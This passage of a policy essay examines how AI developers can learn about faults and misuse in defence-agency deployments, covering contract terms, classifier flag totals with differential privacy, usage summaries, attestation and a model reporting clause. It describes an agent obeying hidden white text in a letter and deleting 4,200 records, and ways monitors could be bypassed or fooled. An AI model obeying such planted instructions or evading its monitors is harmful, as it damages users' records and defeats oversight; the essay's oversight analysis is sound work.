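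It is also somewhat unclear how strict the safeguards are. OpenAI says it does not supply the Department with "guardrails off" models and criticises other developers for relying on usage policies. But in February, Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Department's unclassified systems. Both could be true, because the later agreement covers different systems.

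The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Department say this was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the wording. A government lawyer first told the outlet that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation. The government blacked out the text under the same heading in the 27 February contract. Whether the contract calls for few refusals matters for reporting as well as for safety, because each refusal is a sign that something unusual may be happening, and a model that seldom refuses produces few such signs.

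My overall sympathies aside, the arrangement is probably worth more than 20% for catching model faults and less than OpenAI claims for catching surveillance.

### Google's and xAI's classified terms

Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from press reports. According to 9to5Google, Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request" and has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

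| Developer | Who controls the safeguards | Limits on use | Known means of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI, at its "full discretion" | Three red lines, partly tied to existing law | Cleared staff, classifiers, and a section the government blacked out |
| Google | Google, but it must adjust them on request | Statements that experts consider unenforceable | None |
| xAI | Unknown | Any lawful use | None |

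Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard if it stopped the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other parts might undermine its assurances.

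Filter flags are also a poor measure of misuse when the customer can have the filter loosened. If flags fell by half in a month, Google would need to know whether misuse had fallen or the settings had changed. But Google does learn something from each request to adjust a filter, because the Department has to say which filter is interfering with its work.

Even less is public about xAI. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported in February that the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents it had received by September. The government had not yet released the two companies' classified agreements, so the missing section is weak evidence that those agreements lack oversight.

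### Releasing only the totals

If a developer has no staff inside the agency, the agency could run a classifier itself and release only the number of flags. A small count can still reveal what an individual was working on. If an office has one employee who works on nerve agents, a single flag in the chemical weapons category probably came from that employee's use of the model.

Differential privacy adds random noise to a result to make it hard to tell whether any single record was in the data. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing any one prompt can change the probability of publishing a given total by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

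For a simple count, the noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 when ε = 1. The table gives an invented example, with the noise rounded to whole numbers.

| Week | True flags | Noise | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | +1 | 41 |

In week 3, the extra flag comes from an official who has asked for help making a nerve agent, but the published total is the same as in week 1. A developer that had put the chance of such a request at 50% could be at most 73% sure of it after seeing any total, even if it knew every other prompt. The method cannot be adjusted to reveal this request while hiding the others, because it guarantees to hide each one. An agency that relied on totals would need a separate rule for grave events, such as having someone with a security clearance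 read those flags the same day.

The noise exceeds 5 in either direction less than 1% of the time, so it could not plausibly explain the surge to 41 in week 4. The developer would know that something had changed, but not whether the cause was an attack, a new type of document that triggers false alarms, or a real increase in misuse.

A foreign intelligence service would notice the surge too. If the classifier looks for cyberattacks, 40 flags might mean that a military unit is preparing one. Differential privacy was designed for data such as a census, where individual answers are private but the totals are meant to be published. On a classified network, the total may also be secret, and noise that hides a single prompt would not hide an operation that involves many.

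The agency could release totals every 13 weeks instead. Twelve ordinary weeks and one surge would add up to 76 flags, compared with 39 in a normal quarter, so the developer would still see the rise but not when it happened. It might also hear of an attack three months late.

To hide an employee who might trigger ten flags in a week, the agency would need ten times as much noise as it needs to hide one prompt, with a standard deviation of about 14 flags. An ordinary week would then appear to have 40 or more flags about once in 80 weeks. The protection also weakens as the agency publishes more totals about the same people.

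The developer has to trust whoever runs the classifier and counts the flags, since an agency that wanted to hide misuse could leave flags out of the count. Governments have used differential privacy, most prominently in the 2020 US census. The closest known arrangement for AI models is a former Amazon provision for sharing anonymised classifier metrics with developers. It did not mention differential privacy.

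### Automated summaries of use

A count covers only the categories that somebody thought of beforehand. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, looks for patterns without a list of categories:

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without private details.
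4. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or users.
5. Staff see the remaining groups but not the conversations.

Anthropic used its Clio tool to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. On a government network, a similar tool might show that hundreds of users were asking the model to redo the same kind of translation, which would suggest a fault that nobody had reported.

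Later systems have improved on parts of this. Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual exchanges and then reviews the summaries together. In 2025, Google researchers published Urania, a method that adds differential privacy, so the protection no longer relies only on a model to leave out the right details.

Summaries miss rare events because the system is designed to discard small groups. They are also riskier to release than totals. A title such as "translating intercepted calls about a port" contains no one's name but might be highly classified. Someone with a clearance would have to read every title before it left the network, and would probably remove the most informative ones.

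The agency must trust the summarising model not to leak secrets, and the developer must trust it to describe the traffic accurately. An attacker might manipulate the summaries, since the hidden white text that instructed an agent to delete files could also instruct the summarising model to describe the deletion as routine filing. Anthropic built Clio for its own services, and there is no public record of such a tool sending summaries from a classified network to a developer.

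### Proof that the agreed classifier is running

An agency could switch off a classifier and go on reporting three flags a week. Attestation, which AWS already uses in its government regions to protect customers' data, could make that harder. It would work roughly like this:

1. The developer and the agency agree on one version of the classifier. They record its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
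2. The developer supplies a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
3. A security chip in the agency's machine measures the software that is running. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the agreed one.

On an air-gapped network, someone would have to carry the number in and the signed reply out. The reply contains no prompts or scores, but the developer might get some idea of how heavily the agency uses the model from how many machines reply.

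The proof does not show that prompts pass through the classifier. The agency could run the approved software on one machine and send its sensitive work to another. To prevent this, the developer could encrypt the model's weights so that they unlock only on a machine with the approved classifier. But a model that runs only with the developer's chosen software resembles the kill switch that the Department feared. Letting the Department hold the key would address that fear, but the Department could then unlock the weights on a machine without the classifier.

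Attestation also doesn't show whether the classifier works well or whether anyone reads its flags. Each update changes the fingerprint, so both sides have to agree on a new one.

The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, to some extent, whoever has the machine. In October 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with physical access to a server could extract the signing keys from certain Intel and AMD systems, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Cloud customers usually use attestation to check on the host, but here the developer would be checking on a customer that might own and guard the building. No developer has publicly described using attestation to confirm that a safeguard is running on a classified network.

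### Reproducing a fault with invented prompts

To fix a fault in the model, the developer mostly needs an example it can test, and the example does not have to be real. Suppose a model misreads dates when it summarises a certain kind of military report. An employee with a security clearance could write an invented report about bakery deliveries, with the dates in the same format, and run it 20 times. If the model makes the same mistake in 15 of those runs, the agency has a test it can send to the developer after a security check. The developer can then write hundreds of variations and try to fix the fault.

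If the model reads the bakery's dates correctly, something else is causing the fault, perhaps the military vocabulary or the length of the original. The employee can add those features one at a time, but the fault may appear only with details that cannot leave the network. This method also depends on someone noticing the fault.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, used invented prompts to build a classifier for conversations about making such weapons. The NNSA could not share its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then drew up a list of risk indicators at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, generated test prompts from examples the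 NNSA supplied, and sent back the results. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was tested on more than 300 prompts. It caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

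Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, because a 5.2% miss rate among them produces the overall error rate of 3.8%. A set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless prompts. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true rate on similar prompts could be nearly 4%, which would be far too high for a service where almost all traffic is harmless.

Real traffic proved harder to classify. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East, which hierarchical summarisation then identified as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

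The project shows that an agency and a developer can build and check a safeguard together without exchanging secrets or users' conversations. But the safeguard monitors the public's use of Claude, not the government's. To learn about faults in government use, the two sides would have to swap roles, so that the agency protects its users' prompts and the developer receives invented ones.

The Department of War already has a possible route for telling developers about faults. According to The Intercept, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI could receive briefings on missions and threats, as well as test data sets for military uses, under their 2025 prototype agreements with the Department. Nothing in the published descriptions shows that the Department had to send anything, or that it has used this route to report a fault.

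### Investigating the week with 40 flags

The methods work better together. Suppose the developer has a cleared employee on site at the agency in the earlier example, and the employee looks into the week with 40 flags. If one office's new form is causing false alarms, the employee can make up a form that causes the same false alarms and ask the agency to release it. If an intruder has found a way around the model's safety rules, a made-up prompt might reproduce that method.

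If the office is preparing a lawful secret operation, the employee should send nothing out. But leaders who have ordered illegal surveillance probably won't approve a report about it either. Colleagues outside the network would see the same unexplained number in both cases.

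## What should the contract say?

A contract can assign each safety duty to a party that can perform it, and require that party to pass on what the others need. On a closed network, the agency and its integrator would look for problems because they hold the logs. The developer would fix the model because it has the weights and knows how to train them. The cloud host and the agency would test the fix and install it.

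This works well once somebody has noticed a fault or an intruder, but badly for faults that nobody notices and for misuse ordered by an agency's leaders, who control the records.

A contract can fund regular checks for faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose an official compares 300 randomly chosen summaries with the original documents every three months. At ten minutes a summary, each check takes 50 hours. If the model makes a certain error in 1% of its summaries, the sample has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of containing at least one example. For an error that occurs once in 1,000 summaries, the chance is about one in four.

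### Medical devices

A company that makes heart pumps cannot watch surgeons use them, so US law makes hospitals tell it when something goes badly wrong. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, from the Food and Drug Administration, sets out these duties:

| Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | A death that a device may have caused | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
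| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | A serious injury | The manufacturer, or FDA if nobody knows who made the device | 10 working days |
| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | A malfunction likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again | The manufacturer | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury or a malfunction of that kind | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |

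The hospital's deadline starts when it learns of information, "from any source, that reasonably suggests" that the device may have contributed to the harm, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (2025). Nobody has to prove first that the device was at fault. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), a hospital becomes aware as soon as its medical staff have the information, and a manufacturer generally becomes aware when any employee has it, so managers cannot delay the deadline by avoiding bad news.

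The hospital's report can also start the manufacturer's own 30-day reporting period, because that period too begins with information from any source, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. An agency's notice could likewise start an AI developer's reporting period under the California and New York incident laws, if the harm was serious enough for those laws to apply.

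Importers must report a malfunction that could kill the next patient even if it has hurt nobody, but hospitals do not have to. An integrator is like an importer because it supplies somebody else's product and usually understands it better than the customer does. The importers' rule is therefore the better model for an integrator, although its threshold would still exclude most AI faults, which damage records or decisions more often than they injure people.

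Hospitals have a poor record of reporting problems with medical devices. In 1986 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress then made reporting compulsory for hospitals. According to FDA, the requirement took effect on 28 November 1991.

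The duty did not solve the problem. In 2016 FDA disclosed that it had inspected 17 hospitals and that some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries as the law required. Staff often did not know the rules. A developer could not check for missing reports as FDA did, because it has no inspectors to send into a classified network.

### Defective parts

The manufacturer of a bolt or a chip may never see the aircraft that contains it. The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) is a database that agencies and contractors use to warn each other about defective and counterfeit parts. Its warnings mainly help other users of the same part, so it is a precedent for warning an AI developer's other customers as well as the developer.

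The standard federal contract clause, *Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2024), requires contractors to check the database. They must also report counterfeit parts, and major or critical defects in parts with several uses, within 60 days of learning of the problem or having reason to suspect it. The report must leave out trade secrets and anything else the law forbids them to disclose. A contractor can therefore warn others that a certain chip fails in the cold without describing the missile it came from.

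Defense Department contractors that report a counterfeit electronic part are protected from civil liability for the report if they made a reasonable effort to check the facts.

An agency could not simply add this clause to an AI contract. Contracting officers may not use it when they buy commercial products and services under the usual procedures, which is how agencies buy many language models. The clause also excuses a contractor from reporting an ordinary defect if the manufacturer has supplied the item to only one customer. That exception would be a mistake for AI, because a developer can learn about a fault in its commercial model from thousands of other users, but only one agency can tell it about a fault in a version built for that agency. Sixty days is also far too long to wait for a report of a fault that an attacker can exploit again the next day.

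GIDEP has its own reporting problems. GAO counted 526 reports of suspected counterfeit parts for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, and contractors filed most of them. In its 2016 audit, GAO found that the Defense Department was not checking whether its own agencies reported as required. The department also had no standard for how much evidence a report needed. An AI clause would need to set a low threshold of evidence for reporting and name someone to check that the agency reports.

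### Proposals for AI contracts

Published proposals for AI contracts mostly require the supplier to inform the buyer. GSA's June 2026 draft clause is the most detailed American example. Letson and colleagues list what a contractor's notice of a model change would have to contain: a description of the change, the systems and data it affects, any drawbacks, how the contractor evaluated it, and how to repair or reverse it. An agency could use almost the same form to tell a developer about a fault.

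When a contractor replaces a model, the draft would also give the agency access to both the old and new models for a minimum evaluation period. An agency that found a fault in the new model could keep using the old one until the period ended, but would have no duty to tell the developer why.

In 2025, a group of procurement specialists working with the European Commission updated a set of model clauses for public buyers of AI. Those clauses, too, mainly describe what the supplier owes the public body.

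The closest proposal for reports to developers comes from research on testing by outsiders. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for researchers who report them, and a shared system to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. The proposal was meant for independent researchers, who are free to talk. A government version needs rules about who may release the report, because officials with security clearances can't talk freely.

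### Five designs

In the simplest design, the agency does the monitoring and must notify the developer of any trouble. The agency already has the logs, so no one needs new access. However, the developer depends entirely on the agency's diligence and honesty. If the agency stays silent, the developer will not know it has a complaint to make.

A sanitised report limits what the agency must disclose by describing the fault but not the mission. Where possible, it includes an invented example that reproduces the fault. This works for a fault such as misreading dates, but much less well for surveillance ordered by an agency's leaders, where the problem lies in who is being watched and on what legal basis.

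A cleared contact at the developer can receive more detail sooner, because nobody has to remove the secrets first. The contact can also ask diagnostic questions, such as whether the fault disappears when the document is shorter. But clearances take time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of War vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company to support Top Secret work. A small developer may never be cleared. The contact also cannot brief uncleared colleagues, so most of the people who could repair the model still have to wait for a sanitised version.

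A trusted intermediary would hold the full record and decide what the developer needs. It could be a government testing body, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the agency's inspector general. Aviation has long used such an intermediary. Pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes the names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who report promptly, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal or involved an accident.

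A testing body is better suited to handling faults, because its staff can run the model and see what goes wrong. An inspector general is better suited to handling misconduct, because the office has a legal right to the agency's records and can report to Congress. If a testing body had to accuse other departments of breaking the law, they would soon stop sending it records. An intermediary also collects secrets from many agencies, which recreates part of the danger of letting a developer hold them.

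An update term gives the agency a fixed time to install the developer's fix or explain in writing why it will not. A stricter 2021 order from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, required civilian agencies to repair newly listed software flaws that attackers were already exploiting, generally within two weeks. An updated language model needs more testing than an ordinary patch, so an agency should be free to refuse it. The written explanation may also be the only account the developer gets of how its model behaves inside the government's network.

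| Design | Does news reach the developer? | What leaves the network? | Does the supplier gain a veto? | Can anyone check compliance? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency monitors and notifies | Only if the agency notices and complies | A short notice | No | Only someone who can audit the agency's logs | Relief for the developer from duties it could not perform |
| Sanitised report | Yes, for faults the agency can describe safely | A description and an invented example | No | A cleared reviewer can compare the report with the record | The contracting officer can order a corrected report |
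| Cleared contact | Yes, but to very few people | Nothing, until the agency releases a summary | No, if the contact can only receive information | The contact can, in part | A complaint to the inspector general |
| Trusted intermediary | Only what the intermediary releases | The full record, to the intermediary only | No | Yes, if the intermediary can demand records | An inspector general can report to Congress; a testing body can only advise |
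| Update term | Only through the agency's reasons for refusing | A decision and perhaps a reason | No | Yes, from the dates | The agency takes responsibility for a fault it chose to keep |

The remedies are weak because a developer could rarely show a court what an unsent report had cost it. Shifting responsibility for the harm is more practical. An agency that knew of a fault and hid it should not be able to terminate the contract for that fault or charge anyone for removing the system. GSA's draft already has a related rule, under which a contractor would owe removal costs only if it had failed to fix the problem after written notice.

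None of the five terms is enough by itself. Notification and sanitised reports would handle most faults, and a cleared contact would handle urgent ones on classified networks. Suspected lawbreaking by officials should go to the inspector general. The update term is useful in every case and exposes very little, so an agency that rejected the other four could still accept it.

### A model clause

The following draft combines those parts. Its deadlines and sample size are starting points for negotiation.

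1. Trigger. The agency and the integrator must notify the developer when any of their employees has information, from any source, that reasonably suggests the model contributed to serious harm or a serious loss of data, nearly did so, or obeyed someone who had no right to instruct it. They do not have to prove the cause.
2. Contents. The report gives the model's version, the type of task, what went wrong, how serious the harm was, whether the fault recurs, and what protection is already in place. It includes an invented example if the agency can make one. It leaves out real prompts, names, places and targets.
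3. Deadlines. The developer receives a first notice within 72 hours and a full report within 10 working days. Every three months the agency sends a list of lesser faults, or a signed statement that it found none.
4. Route. Unclassified reports go to the developer's security team. Sensitive but unclassified reports go, encrypted, to named employees who have accepted the agency's handling rules. Classified reports go to a cleared contact over a network approved for that level, or to a government testing body if the developer has no such contact. Within 10 working days, the agency must also release an unclassified version or record why it cannot.
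5. Checks. Every three months the agency compares 300 randomly chosen outputs with their sources. Once a year the inspector general compares the agency's logs with the reports it sent.
6. Use of reports. The developer may use a report to repair its models for all customers. It may not use the report for marketing or try to work out which operation it came from.
7. Updates. The agency has 5 working days to decide on a new filter or system instruction and 45 days to decide on a new model. It must install the fix, or record its reason for refusing and what it will do instead.
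8. Questions. The developer may ask in writing whether its model worked properly during a particular event. Within 10 working days, the agency must answer "yes", "no" or "we cannot say". The agency may not end the contract, refuse to renew it, lower a performance rating or seek to exclude the supplier because of a question or a report.
9. Operations. The developer has no right under this clause to approve, delay or stop an operation, or to hear about one in advance.
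10. Suspected lawbreaking. Anyone working under the contract who suspects that officials are using the model unlawfully may tell the inspector general, through channels approved for the information.
11. Responsibility. The agency may not penalise the developer or the integrator for a fault that the agency knew about and failed to report to them. The developer is not in breach of a duty to detect or report something it had no means of learning.

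The trigger takes its wording from the medical-device rules, and the 10-working-day deadline matches the one for hospitals. The 72-hour deadline matches the one GSA proposed for security incidents, so an integrator already writing to the contracting officer could prepare both notices at once.

The contract has to explicitly permit the developer to repair the model for all customers, because GSA's limits on the use of government data might otherwise forbid it.

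The developer often has no contract with the agency, so it might be unable to enforce a promise between the agency and the integrator. US courts generally let an outsider enforce a government contract only if the contract shows an intention to benefit that outsider directly. The agency and the integrator should therefore name the developer as an intended beneficiary in their contract. The integrator should also repeat the relevant terms in its own agreement with the developer or the cloud host.

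### The deleted records under the clause

In the earlier example, an agent on a closed network followed instructions hidden in white text in a letter and deleted 4,200 records, and nobody was required to tell the developer. Under the model clause, the 72 hours would start at noon on Tuesday, when a records manager saw that the agent's account had deleted the records, and the first notice would be due at noon on Friday. The security team found the hidden text on Wednesday, so that notice could explain what caused the deletion.

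The full report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The model version running on Monday night |
| Type of task | Filing scanned letters |
| What went wrong | The agent obeyed hidden text telling it to treat records as duplicates and delete them |
| Harm | 4,200 records deleted and 300 permanently lost; no injuries |
| Does it recur? | Yes, in 17 of 20 test runs with an invented letter about a library card |
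| Protection in place | The agent can no longer delete files, and the scanner discards hidden text |

The developer could test its other models on the library letter that day. It could send the agency a filter the following week, and the agency would have five working days to install it or explain why not. The developer would learn nothing about the people whose records disappeared or about who sent the letter.

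The integrator would still be reluctant to draw attention to the permissions it gave the agent, but its engineer would know that the contract allowed a call to the developer. The agency would have to give the same notice, so the integrator could not conceal the matter on its own.

The report would not bring back the 300 lost records, and by Friday the agency would already have protected itself against a repeat, so most of the benefit would go to the developer's other customers. This is a weakness of the clause, because a busy records office has little reason to spend two days helping them. The office would benefit from other agencies' reports, but only if their contracts included the clause too.

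### How could a developer safely ask about an operation?

Anthropic's question about the Maduro operation reached the head of the Department of War through a chain of conversations. According to Albergotti, the question came up during one of Palantir's regular check-ins with Anthropic. A department official told Fox News that a Palantir executive told the Pentagon about the question because it had alarmed him.

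Michael then went to Hegseth. On a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026), Michael recalled wondering whether a guardrail or a refusal might stop the software during the next operation like this one and leave people at risk. He said the episode made the Pentagon's leaders realise how much they might depend on one supplier.

Nobody has published the Anthropic official's exact words. According to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), a senior administration official said that the Anthropic official asked whether Claude had been part of the raid, and that the question suggested Anthropic "might not approve if it was".

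A written question with a stated purpose would have left less to interpret. If Anthropic had asked "Did the model work properly?" under the clause, the department could have answered "we cannot say" and revealed nothing. Asking this way would not have removed Michael's deeper worry about relying on one supplier. The department could address that better by approving a second supplier.

It is less certain that a contract could protect a developer from the consequences of asking. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit listed the question among the reasons the department gave for excluding Claude. Michael had written that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. But the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, so the ruling does not establish that a question alone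 would be enough to exclude a developer.

The majority's reading of the statute is more worrying for suppliers. The technology trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the court took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive. In her dissent, Judge Henderson objected that this reading would treat a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions as a security risk. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

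Under the majority's reading, the ninth term of the model clause protects the supplier as well as the government. A developer that can ask a question but cannot restrict, change or withhold anything does not obviously deny or manipulate the system. It would be much more exposed if it could also suspend service.

Still, a contracting officer cannot waive the secretary's power under the statute. The promise not to retaliate might help a developer argue that an exclusion was arbitrary, but it could not prevent one. Existing law has a similar gap. It protects many contractors' employees from reprisals by their employers for reporting wrongdoing, but it does not guarantee that a company will get the next order after it asks an awkward question.

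### Why would an agency report its own failures?

An agency with a duty to report its mistakes often would not do so. Hospitals underreported even when the law required reports and patients had died, and an agency can hide its mistakes behind secrecy rules that hospitals do not have. The model clause makes it somewhat harder to stay silent by giving the integrator the same duty as the agency. It also requires an official to sign a statement if there is nothing to report, because people are more careful about signing a false statement than about forgetting to send a form.

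The annual audit helps only if the inspector general is independent and has staff who understand the logs, and neither is certain. The clause would probably achieve very little against leaders who have ordered the misuse and can intimidate the auditor. Congress and the courts would have to deal with such leaders.

Sanitising a report also takes time, and the people who can do it usually have more urgent work. The two deadlines allow for this. The agency might send only the model's version and a category, such as "obeys hidden text", in the first 72 hours, and send the invented example later. If security reviewers agreed on a list of categories that are safe to share when the parties signed the contract, an official could choose one without a fresh review.

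A fault report can still reveal a mission, for example if the dialect a model mistranslates points to a particular country. A testing body could reduce the risk by collecting reports from several agencies and passing them on together without naming the source. But this would make it harder for the developer to ask follow-up questions or judge how urgently the agency needed the repair. If a fault can't be described safely, as will be true of a few, the agency should withhold the report and record the reason for the inspector general.

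Suppliers have their own reasons to avoid the clause. An integrator might lose its next contract after reporting a failure in its product. A developer might lose the sale by asking for the clause. When Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders in February 2026, he told them the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Trade associations told the same court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

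No developer can easily secure reporting terms alone, because an agency that dislikes them can buy from a competitor that doesn't ask for them. GSA and the Department of War could put the same clause in every language model contract so that no company would have to ask, but they would have to want the reports. The update term is probably the easiest place to start, because it only requires an agency to make a decision by a certain date and write it down.
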